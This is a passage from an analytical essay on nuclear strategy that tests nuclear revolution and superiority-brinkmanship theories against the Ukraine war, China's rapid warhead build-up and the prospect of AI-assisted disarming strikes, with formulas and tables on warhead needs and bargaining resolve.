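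Another claim is that Russia achieved as much as it did because it had far more *theatre* nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for regional use. Russia has well over a thousand and the United States has about 200. The 2023 posture commission wanted better American theatre forces. With more of them, a president might have feared Russian nuclear use less and armed Ukraine faster. But in 2022 the United States already had nuclear bombs in Europe and a low-yield warhead on its submarines, and it still planned a conventional reply to Russian nuclear use. Biden said he feared a third world war, and more theatre weapons would not obviously have reduced that fear.

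### Which predictions does the war test?

Both theories predict that NATO and Russia would avoid fighting each other, so the absence of a direct war between them does not favour either theory. The war in Ukraine also cannot show what happens when the balance between the largest arsenals shifts, because that balance has hardly changed. The Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel reports that Russia deployed 78 more warheads in the year to January 2026, an increase of under 5 per cent.

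Britain is a slightly better test. By SIPRI's count, Russia has about twenty times as many usable warheads as Britain, so on Kroenig's theory Britain should have been especially cautious. Yet it promised Ukraine modern Western tanks and sent long-range missiles before the United States did. Kroenig could reply that the American arsenal protected Britain. He rejected that kind of reasoning for the Suez crisis, but the two allies were at odds then and on the same side over Ukraine. Even so, American protection wouldn't explain why Germany, which also had it, moved more slowly.

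Russia's advantage in theatre nuclear weapons is also a partial test of whether superiority gives bargaining power. If that advantage gave Russia leverage, the West should have been more cautious than the stakes alone would explain. The West's delays fit that prediction, but they also fit a fear of nuclear war that doesn't depend on who has more theatre weapons. We can't separate the two explanations because we can't observe the same war with equal theatre forces.

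Ukraine's resistance supports Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument that nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence. Russia could have destroyed Ukraine's cities without fearing Ukrainian nuclear retaliation, but Ukraine refused its demands. Ukrainians thought they were fighting for their country's survival, and Russia had reasons not to use nuclear weapons that had nothing to do with Ukraine's own forces. Because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, its resistance doesn't count against either nuclear revolution theory or superiority-brinkmanship theory.

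The war has not yet shown what Putin would do if his army collapsed and he was about to lose Crimea. The American estimate of up to a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use applied only to that situation. Russia's retreats in 2022 stopped short of that point, and its army later regained the initiative.

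## Why is China expanding its nuclear arsenal?

The balance between the American and Chinese arsenals is changing quickly, unlike the balance between the American and Russian ones. Estimates of China's arsenal in 2020 ranged from 200 to 320 warheads, and China now has about 620. For decades before this expansion, it came closer than either superpower to following the advice of nuclear revolution theorists, so its reasons for changing course matter to both theories.

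### What was the old posture?

China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and immediately promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It then built its arsenal slowly, reaching around 75 warheads by 1975. In 1991 it had only four silo-based missiles that could reach the continental United States. Its one missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol, and crews stored the warheads apart from the missiles. In the 1980s China tested a neutron bomb, which is suited to killing troops on a battlefield, but never deployed it.

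The political scientist Wu Riqiang argues that Chinese leaders settled for *uncertain* retaliation. They thought China could deter an attacker who might well destroy its whole nuclear force but could not be sure of doing so. This is close to Waltz's standard for a sufficient arsenal. Wu later modelled American first strikes on China and found that the Chinese force was highly vulnerable in 2000, and that even in 2010 China was far from sure of landing a single warhead in return.

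Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, two American specialists, think Chinese leaders always wanted assured retaliation, but Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping never worked out what it would require. If so, the leaders may only now be getting the force they always wanted, whereas Wu's view implies that they have changed their minds about how much is enough.

### How many warheads does China have?

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so the table compares estimates from the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress with SIPRI's estimates for January of each year.

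| Year | Pentagon estimate | Pentagon projection | SIPRI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | | 320 |
| 2021 | | Up to 1,000 by 2030 | 350 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 | 350 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 410 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 500 |
| 2025 | Low 600s "through 2024" | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 600 |
| 2026 | | | 620 |

China's stockpile has tripled since 2020 by the Pentagon's figures and nearly doubled by SIPRI's. The recent agreement between the two is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also estimate about 620 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, but they can match the Pentagon's total from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Without those warheads, their count would be about 460.

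American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which was several times too high. More recently, China has built faster than Washington expected. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the general who then ran US Strategic Command as saying that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Schneider thinks the Pentagon still has a poor record of judging the arsenal's growth.

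The projection of 1,000 warheads by 2030 seems to extend the growth rate of 2019–23. But the Pentagon reported slower production in 2024, without explaining why, and SIPRI's figures show that China added only about 20 warheads during 2025. China would have to add about 76 a year to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030. Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’* reports that Trump said, "They'll catch us within 10 years," the day after the Shenzhen summit. Matching today's American stockpile in 10 years would take about 300 new warheads a year, three times the largest annual rise in SIPRI's series.

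Plutonium may limit growth too. According to Kristensen and colleagues, China had about 2.9 tonnes for weapons in 2023, perhaps enough for 1,000 warheads. To build many more, it would need to produce more plutonium. Two fast-breeder reactors under construction in Fujian could, by some estimates, produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 more warheads at the same amount per warhead. China says the reactors are civilian, and some experts think they would be a very inefficient way to make bombs.

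### What has it built?

Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in three fields in its northern deserts: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 near Yulin. It is also building 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles. The Pentagon thinks that China has loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though crews could have loaded missiles between photographs. If each desert silo held one single-warhead missile, China's intercontinental missiles could carry about 600 warheads, up from just over 400 now.

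China has six missile submarines and is building more. Their newer missile, the JL-3, can reach the north-western United States from northern Chinese waters, but not from the South China Sea, where the submarines are mainly based. The submarines are also noisy, so in a war China would probably keep them in protected waters near home. The Pentagon has described their patrols as "near-continuous", but satellite images showed all six in port or at the shipyard on 8 March 2026. No American official has publicly confirmed that the submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol.

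China is also preparing to launch faster. It probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and the Pentagon believes it is moving towards launch on warning, which the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike". In a 2021 exercise, a commander learned that an enemy missile would destroy his battalion in five minutes. Instead of evacuating, he ordered his crews to fire their own missile on the spot. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit had a nuclear role.

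This doesn't prove that China has adopted a launch-on-warning policy. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had at most 34 warheads deployed in January 2026, so most of its missiles could not launch a warhead at a few minutes' notice. Early-warning satellites could also serve a missile defence system. But a country doesn't need 320 fixed silos and a warning network unless it wants at least the option of firing quickly.

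### What does Beijing say?

China's official nuclear policy has not changed. In a white paper in late 2025, the government repeated that it would not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" and that it keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security". The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* quotes the official line that China "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". In April 2026, China told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its forces stay at a "moderate" level of alert. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, would raise that level under a nuclear threat, and China would retaliate if attacked.

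China has never defined "minimum", so these statements are compatible with almost any number of warheads. Launch on warning is harder to reconcile with them, because China would fire before any enemy warhead had exploded. Chinese officials have said publicly that this would break the no-first-use pledge. Officials have also said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

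### Is China afraid of being disarmed?

The most common explanation is that China's old force was becoming too easy to destroy. The United States has more accurate warheads, precise conventional missiles, better satellites and interceptors that might stop any missiles that survived a first strike. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023) identify a second concern in Chinese-language debates. As China's conventional forces grow stronger in East Asia, Chinese strategists expect Washington to rely more on low-yield nuclear weapons, perhaps against a fleet crossing to Taiwan. China's growing conventional strength therefore makes it feel less safe from nuclear attack, and its nuclear response then alarms the United States. *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (2023), an essay the three adapted from the article, concludes that American strategy is fuelling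 the build-up.

The earlier formula for how many warheads get through shows how a fearful planner could justify a much larger force. Turned round, it gives the number of warheads a state needs if it wants L of them to land:

N = L / ((1 − k) × (1 − d))

Again, k is the share of warheads the enemy destroys on the ground, and d is the share its defences stop. Suppose China wants 50 warheads to reach the United States.

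| What Chinese planners expect | Warheads needed |
|---|---|
| A strike destroys 80 per cent, no defences | 250 |
| A strike destroys 90 per cent, no defences | 500 |
| A strike destroys 90 per cent, defences stop half the rest | 1,000 |
| Half the force survives or launches in time, defences stop half the rest | 200 |

The arsenal in the third row is four times the size of the one in the first, though both are meant only for retaliation. The last row shows that a survivable or fast-launching force could serve the same purpose with fewer warheads than China has now.

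Silos help China by forcing an attacker to use many warheads. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 desert silos, and each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of success, only about 13 silos would survive. But the attack would use 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed, and leave fewer for attacking mobile missiles. The United States would have to hit the empty silos too, unless it knew which were empty. The fields are also beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. With early warning from satellites, China could fire the silo missiles before the attack arrived, so building satellites and silos together makes more sense than building either alone.

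Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that such calculations were the main cause. Zhao, a nuclear specialist who used to work in Beijing, offers four reasons:

- American forces improved gradually, and China had not rushed to build when Ronald Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983 or when George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002.
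- Silos are a poor answer to missile defence. Russia, which has the same worry, chose to develop missiles that can fly around the defences.
- Senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still arguing shortly before the discovery of the silos that the deterrent was largely credible.
- When foreign researchers found the silos in 2021, Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills. A government reacting to an American threat had every reason to blame Washington.

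The experts' surprise is weak evidence, since Zhao reports that Beijing had shut most of them out of its decisions. The timing also has an innocent explanation, because China was much poorer in 1983 and 2002. Silos are a poor answer to missile defence but a reasonable one to a first strike. The windmill story is harder to explain. A government might want to hide silos while they were empty and easy to attack, but China kept playing down the build-up long after the photographs were public.

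### What difference does Golden Dome make?

In January 2025 Trump ordered a new missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. Earlier American governments had said their homeland defences were meant to stop attacks from small arsenals such as North Korea's. Trump's order also covered attacks by "peer" and "near-peer" rivals, which in practice means Russia and China. China's foreign ministry objected in May 2025, saying the plan would increase the danger of space becoming a battlefield.

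Golden Dome can't have caused the build-up, since work on the silos began almost five years before it was announced. It could still affect how large the arsenal becomes. A system that stopped half of China's surviving warheads would double the arsenal China needed for the same retaliation. Chinese planners have to plan for the system years before they know whether it works, because reactors and missiles take as long to build as interceptors do.

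China has possible ways to get past Golden Dome besides adding warheads. In 2021 it tested a glide vehicle that flew about 40,000 kilometres and could approach the United States from an unexpected direction. A large salvo from a few silo fields could also overwhelm interceptors in orbit, because at any moment most of them would be over other parts of the earth. If China keeps adding warheads quickly despite having these alternatives, fear of Golden Dome will be a less convincing explanation for the buildup.

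### Does Xi expect a larger arsenal to win respect?

Zhao thinks the main motive is political. He argues that Xi expected the United States to become more hostile as China caught up, and believed that visible strategic power would make Washington back off. In 2012 Xi told missile officers to build a "powerful" force, a word earlier leaders had rarely used to describe it. He made the missile force a full military service in 2015, and in 2016 he called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of great-power status. In March 2021, as relations with Washington worsened, he told the armed forces to "accelerate" their work on strategic deterrence.

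Li Bin, a leading Chinese nuclear expert, has long argued that the United States becomes more aggressive in general when it believes it has nuclear superiority over China, and that Chinese policy aimed to prevent this even when the arsenal was small. Xi has praised Russia for putting nuclear forces first when its economy was in trouble. Other Chinese commentators conclude that Russia's arsenal made Washington more cautious.

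Xi's belief is about perceived advantage, much like Schlesinger's case for essential equivalence. Unlike Kroenig's theory, it does not seem to rest on a calculation of who would lose more in a war. But like Kroenig, Xi assumes that an unfavourable nuclear balance invites pressure.

Respect doesn't require nuclear parity, and Zhao finds no statement by a senior leader that China is seeking it. Chinese generals talk about "asymmetric" counterbalancing, in which a smaller force can make a stronger enemy hesitate. Zhao suspects that Xi is deciding step by step, without a final arsenal size in mind.

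Zhao's explanation accounts well for the speed of the buildup. Silos are quick to build, and he takes them as a sign that Xi cared more about raising numbers rapidly than about whether the missiles would survive an attack. But the explanation relies mostly on speeches, party documents and one military professor's account of what Xi said in private, and leaders commonly praise weapons they have decided to buy for other reasons. It could also fit an arsenal of almost any size, because only Xi knows how much respect is enough.

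### Is it cover for a war over Taiwan?

China may want a force that would let it attack Taiwan while deterring the United States from using nuclear weapons, or from fighting at all. Eisenhower worried about this kind of nuclear "umbrella" in 1958. Russia's nuclear arsenal probably kept NATO troops out of Ukraine, and Chinese planners have almost certainly noticed.

A secure second-strike force could deter attacks on China or protect it from retaliation while it attacks others, so we can't tell from the silos which purpose China has in mind. Its weapons for use within Asia offer more of a clue. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam and carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Kristensen and colleagues guess that about 100 nuclear warheads are assigned to it. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons.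 Such weapons would let China respond to a limited American strike on a Chinese invasion fleet without attacking American cities.

But China would want the same weapons if it simply feared a limited American strike, as Hiim and colleagues argue. Chinese writings rarely discuss a nuclear shield directly. China also shows little sign of having closely integrated its nuclear and conventional planning, which it would need to do if the shield were its main aim. The shield could still be a welcome by-product. The Carnegie Endowment paper, though sceptical about superiority, accepts that a China able to match American capabilities might act more aggressively towards Taiwan.

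### Do the generals want it?

Some of the new weapons do little to help China's arsenal survive a first strike. China's only nuclear bomber, the H-6N, is a regional aircraft. The liquid-fuelled missiles in the new mountain silos are probably easier to destroy than solid-fuelled ones, because they take longer to prepare for launch. The submarines are noisy, which makes them easier to detect. A simple explanation for building these weapons is that the missile force, the navy and the air force each wanted a share of the nuclear arsenal.

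Zhao describes how the restraints on the military's nuclear ambitions disappeared. Mao and Deng had limited those ambitions, and civilian scientists with access to the leaders often favoured arms control. Under Xi, officials have more to fear from doing too little than from doing too much, so they tend to go beyond his general instructions. Some civilian experts voiced doubts about the silos but later stopped.

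This resembles the domestic pressure that nuclear revolution theorists blamed for the Cold War arms race, but the Chinese military didn't push a reluctant leader into expansion. Xi himself wanted to expand, as American presidents did in Green's account of the 1970s. In 2023 Xi also removed the missile force's two senior officers after a corruption investigation and replaced them with men from the navy and air force. American intelligence had found silo lids that did not open properly. Domestic interests may explain the odd mixture of weapons better than they explain the decision to expand.

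### What would tell the explanations apart?

The four motives can all operate at once, but they lead to different expectations.

| Motive | What China should build | When it should stop | Behaviour in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being disarmed | Forces that survive or launch in time | When it trusts that enough warheads would land | Calmer, with less reason to use weapons early |
| Respect | Forces that rivals can see | When Washington treats it as an equal, if ever | Expects rivals to give way sooner |
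| Cover over Taiwan | A secure force and regional weapons | When it thinks the United States would stay out | Readier to use conventional force |
| Domestic interests | Something for each service | When the leader says so | No clear change |

Nuclear revolution theory can explain China's expansion up to a secure second-strike capability. Jervis and Glaser never thought that a force as exposed as China's in 2000 was enough, and they would consider it sensible to move missiles out of reach. The theory gives no reason for China to keep expanding once it is certain that enough warheads would land in retaliation. That point is hard to locate, because under the formula it could be 200 warheads or 1,000.

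Superiority-brinkmanship theory gives China a reason to keep expanding its arsenal, even while it is still behind. In the earlier example of moderate losses, the stronger side's resolve was 18 per cent and the weaker side's was 9.5 per cent. If China's build-up raises American losses in a war from 100 to 180 while China's own stay at 200, American resolve falls to 20/190, or 10.5 per cent. Most of the American advantage is then gone, although the United States still has several times as many warheads. Past that point, China could gain an edge only by reducing its own losses, which would require the ability to destroy American weapons.

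Growth that levels off at about 1,000 warheads would therefore fit nuclear revolution theory better, but only if China could have built more. The slowdown since 2024 may have happened because of corruption, purges or a shortage of plutonium, rather than because China is satisfied with the size of its arsenal. If China makes much more weapon-grade plutonium, it is probably planning to go well beyond 1,000 warheads.

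The kinds of weapons China builds are better evidence of its aims than the total number. China would need about 800 accurate warheads just to threaten the roughly 400 American missile silos, and it would still have to find American submarines at sea. Heavy investment in both accurate warheads and finding submarines would be hard to explain if China wanted only to be able to retaliate. China is far from having this combined capability, and Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that its expansion will bring parity.

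The United States could also learn about China's motives by offering to limit its missile defences. If China mainly fears being disarmed, it should be willing to limit its warheads in return, though it might care more about how the United States treats it if it wants status. China has so far insisted on better political relations before nuclear limits, which fits Zhao's account, but nobody has tested its position with a serious offer on missile defence. The United States could try this in the dialogue that Xi, Trump and Putin agreed to in Shenzhen.

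China's behaviour in crises after it acquires a secure second-strike force would be the most direct evidence on which theory is right. Under both theories, a state may become bolder when it first acquires such a force, because it has less reason to fear a disarming attack. The theories differ on whether enlarging the arsenal further makes it bolder still. If China grew steadily more willing to run nuclear risks as its arsenal grew from secure to very large, while the stakes stayed the same, that would favour Kroenig's theory. But China's navy and air force are also growing, so it might become bolder because it expects to win a conventional battle.

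## Which theory predicts leverage from a believed AI-enabled ability to disarm?

China's new silos make its missiles harder to destroy, but some Chinese military researchers fear that artificial intelligence could help American forces detect, track and strike the missiles faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports this concern from a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, published on 23 November 2026. Two of the researchers, from the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could cut the time Washington needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) adds that the review doesn't show that AI can already find the missiles and contains no official statement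 from Beijing.

### How could AI help a state disarm its rival?

To disarm a nuclear rival, a state has to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, slow its leaders' response and intercept whatever survives. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed most of these tasks in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They think AI will help with each task but probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

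AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes. But the ocean is huge and almost opaque to radar, and it is getting noisier while submarines get quieter. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one submarine has probably failed.

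AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. An AI system that narrowed the search area would also reduce the number of warheads needed to cover it. The defender's countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers or faster trucks, are mostly cheap and don't require good AI.

Attacks on command systems are the hardest to judge. A cyberattack might delay a rival's orders long enough for the attacker to find more of its weapons. But the attacker can't test its software on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a war. Cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that Britain has been destroyed.

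Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects more from AI. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach because it costs too much, not because physics rules it out. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. The leading country could then afford radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. His longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country would need two to five years to break out once its AI lead was big enough. He thinks only the United States and China could try.

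The argument depends heavily on costs. Pimpale imagines a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, so a rival can always add missiles more cheaply than the other side can stop them. The advantage would be reversed if the interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut he forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

Pimpale's own evidence makes even a tenfold cut look difficult. At the two American rocket companies he examines, research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration about a fifth. If AI made both free, the other 31 to 51 per cent would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects AI to cut manufacturing costs as well, since many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing, and he expects larger savings on military products. He may be right,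 but this part of his forecast has the least evidence.

A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean missile as it climbs. Pimpale's longer study suggests a constellation of about 100,000. If the number of interceptors needed grew in proportion to the number of missiles, that many could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place, and fewer if the missiles were modern and faster. This might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very good first strike, but not a full salvo from China's desert silos.

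Other writers hold positions between these two. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would break deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons are old, simple technology that outsiders can't hack directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the argument of Edward Geist, a RAND scholar, that AI may improve deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine". For example, an AI that can recognise a launcher can also help design a more convincing dummy.

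According to the forum post, the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could respond, but small nuclear powers are much more exposed. In its forecast, Russia might hold out for a while and then fall behind, because it has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI.

### What does a 90 per cent chance of success mean?

People who discuss disarming strikes often use the same percentage to mean different things. Winter-Levy's example is a strike that destroys 90 per cent of a rival's weapons, which would leave China with 62 of its 620 warheads. A strike with a 90 per cent chance of destroying *all* the weapons would be far harder to achieve.

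Suppose a rival has 300 launchers and a disarming strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need about a 99.965 per cent chance against each.

Suppose that a state has a 90 or 99 per cent chance of disarming its rival completely. In the formula for resolve, let winning the dispute be worth 10 to each side and conceding −10. For the attacker, a war is worth −1,000 if the strike fails and −5 if it succeeds, because a successful attacker escapes retaliation but suffers some political damage. The rival loses 1,000 in any war, so its resolve stays at about 2 per cent.

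| Chance that the strike fully disarms the rival | Average value of war to the stronger state | Its resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 2% |
| 50% | −503 | 4% |
| 90% | −105 | 17% |
| 99% | −15 | 80% |

Superiority-brinkmanship theory therefore expects leverage to rise by degrees as the chance of success rises. With a 90 per cent chance, the stronger state could outlast a rival that had nearly nine times as much at stake, and with a 99 per cent chance, one that had forty times as much. But going from no chance to an even chance adds only two points to the state's resolve, while going from 90 to 99 per cent adds more than sixty. Just below 99.5 per cent, R passes 1, and the state would rather fight than concede. So even if Kroenig is right, most of the leverage comes from the last and most difficult improvements.

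Nuclear revolution theory allows that this capability could matter, since Jervis and Waltz both made an exception for a disarming strike. A 99 per cent chance of success would arguably meet Waltz's standard of "high confidence", and the theory would then give no reason to expect the weaker side to bargain as an equal.

The two theories disagree most about the 90 per cent row. A nuclear revolution theorist would expect a president who faced a one-in-ten chance of national ruin if war came to behave much like one who was sure of ruin, so his resolve would stay near 2 per cent. The formula puts it at 17 per cent. A 17 per cent risk of war with a one-in-ten chance of ruin is a 1.7 per cent risk of ruin, about what the president would have accepted without the new capability, so he is no more reckless than before. The dispute is about whether leaders multiply the two risks in this way. Kennedy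 grew more doubtful about superiority during the Cuban crisis after the military told him to expect some Soviet weapons to get through, which suggests that at least one leader did not.

A leader could also order the strike deliberately, without any brinkmanship. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build AGI, gives a formula for how much he would have to gain before it paid. That paper sets the threshold at

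(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage if it fails and I is a cost that the attacker bears either way. With D at 1,000 and I at 15, the prize would have to be worth about 128 if π were 90 per cent and about 25 if it were 99 per cent. In the example above, winning instead of conceding is worth 20, so a deliberate strike wouldn't pay in either case, though at 99 per cent it comes close.

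The political damage from a strike, which Lebovic stresses, matters too. If a successful strike were worth −25 to the attacker instead of −5, because it had killed millions of people, the attacker's resolve at a 99 per cent chance of success would fall from 80 to 45 per cent. At a 90 per cent chance, its resolve would hardly change. Pimpale thinks that more accurate missiles with very small warheads could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. If so, accuracy would add most to a state's leverage when the state was already nearly certain of success.

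### Who has to believe it?

The example assumes that everyone knows the chance of success. In practice, the two governments could hold different beliefs, and the theories predict different results depending on what each one believes.

| Situation | Nuclear revolution theory | Superiority-brinkmanship theory |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is real and both sides know it | Leverage is possible, because the rival can no longer retaliate | Very great leverage |
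| Both sides believe in it, but nobody has tested it | Little leverage while a few warheads might well survive | Leverage in proportion to each side's estimate |
| Only the rival believes in it | The rival should make its forces safer | The rival gives way sooner |
| Only the stronger side believes in it | More danger and no reliable gain | The stronger side runs more risk and may win, if war doesn't come first |

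**If the capability is real and both sides know it**, superiority could matter under both theories. Goldstein and Salib write that the only country with a working nuclear arsenal could "dictate terms to the rest of the world" and perhaps demand tribute. Pimpale expects such a country to have "enormous leverage", because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that the ability to disarm an opponent would bring leverage so easily. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and didn't use it to dominate the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise attack. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 although he had no nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that even a state with a nuclear monopoly doesn't win every dispute, though the American arsenal was still small then. Winter-Levy also cites the American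 defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but these are weaker evidence because Washington never seriously threatened to destroy either opponent with nuclear weapons.

The size of the demand should also matter, because a government that expects to lose nearly everything by conceding may strike first, as in the example of the frightened state. Demands for tribute or annexation are the most likely to provoke this.

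**Both sides believe in the ability, but nobody has tested it.** This case is more realistic, because no state can rehearse an attack on every submarine, silo and launcher at once. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system knows where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to stake the country on a system that had never done the job.

That doubt has a large effect in the formula. Suppose the planners report a 99 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that their analysis is wrong, perhaps because the AI mistakes decoys for launchers. If it is wrong, the strike fails. The chance of success is then about 89 per cent, and his resolve falls from 80 to 16 per cent. More accurate sensors wouldn't restore his resolve, because his doubt is about the analysis. A nuclear revolution theorist can therefore accept the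 planners' figure and still expect little leverage.

A crisis would reduce the chance of success further. The strike in Pimpale's study, like the strike on Russia that Lieber and Press modelled, is most feasible "out of the blue". If dispersal cut the chance of success from 99 to 60 per cent, the stronger state's resolve would fall to about 5 per cent.

The rival doesn't know how much the president doubts his planners, so it might still back down. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that uncertainty about the nuclear balance could push states into an arms race but also make a first strike less tempting.

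**Only the rival believes in it.** The Chinese studies come closest to this case, although nobody outside the American government can be sure that the capability doesn't exist. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, fear of the capability could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. China has also spread out its forces, and in July it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. These are attempts to restore its ability to retaliate, as a nuclear revolution theorist would recommend. They don't count against Kroenig's theory, because Washington hasn't made a demand that relies on the supposed advantage. The Chinese researchers may also be more worried than China's leaders, who haven't said what they think.

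**Only the stronger side believes in it.** As with other mismatched beliefs about the nuclear balance, superiority-brinkmanship theory predicts that the rival will eventually give way, though both states may first run risks that neither planned. If the stronger side's belief is false, its leaders could order a strike that they think is almost sure to work, and retaliation could destroy their country.

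AI makes such mismatches more likely. Winter-Levy points out that if the United States got better at analyzing data it already collects, a rival would see no change. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in paper filters, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe the monopoly had ended. The Modern War Institute essay notes that advanced AI is unlikely to have any equivalent of those filters.

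### Can a state use the advantage without losing it?

Like the United States when it tracked Soviet submarines, a state has to choose between revealing its advantage and protecting it. Pimpale's longer study compares a public build-up with a secret one. If the build-up is public, the weaker state might capitulate without a war, and spies have little to expose, but the weaker state also learns what it has to defend against. If the build-up is secret, the weaker state prepares no defences, but it also has no reason to concede, so the capability is useful only in a nuclear war.

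Some advantages are easier to reveal than others. Everyone can see thousands of interceptors in orbit, so a rival would have years to respond. The stronger state might have to hand over a list of mobile launchers' positions to prove that it could find them. The rival would then move the launchers and look for whatever had given them away. Revealing a security flaw in the rival's command network would give an even more short-lived advantage, because the rival would look for the flaw and repair it.

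Suppose the revealed advantage starts at a 99 per cent chance of success and the rival's countermeasures reduce it to 50 per cent within a year. In the example above, the stronger state's resolve would fall from 80 to 4 per cent, so it has a reason to press its demands quickly. It should find it easiest to win concessions that the rival can't take back later, such as territory, but rivals resist those hardest.

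Pimpale thinks the country with better AI would keep its lead, because it could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. How quickly the rival can respond depends partly on the weapon. Netting and dummy launchers take weeks or months, while *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class missile submarine has been under construction since 2020 and is due to be finished in 2031. A breakthrough against submarines could therefore last much longer than one against truck-mounted launchers. The Modern War Institute essay expects decisive leads to be "fleeting and hard to assess in real time", which would make them poor bargaining tools even when real.

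The rival may also think the claim is a bluff, because it knows a government that can gain concessions by claiming to have a secret AI system will be tempted to claim one even if it has none. The stronger state can overcome this doubt only by providing more proof, which gives away more of its advantage.

Or the rival may act before the advantage is complete. Some people think a country that alone had far superior AI would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could get its way on everything indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a government that feared a rival would gain this advantage might risk nuclear war to prevent it. To address this problem, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutually-assured AI malfunction", a strategy in which each great power deters the others from seeking dominance by being able to sabotage their AI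 projects. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only if it came before the leading country had trained its best systems, and that physical attacks on data centres would probably start wars.

So pursuing the advantage could cause a crisis years before it produced any leverage. Pimpale expects governments to build more warheads, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning if they merely fear losing their deterrent. Other nuclear states could react too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as it becomes easier to destroy nuclear weapons preventively, every nuclear power has to assume that its own are at greater risk. For example, an American system built to find Chinese launchers would also worry Russia.

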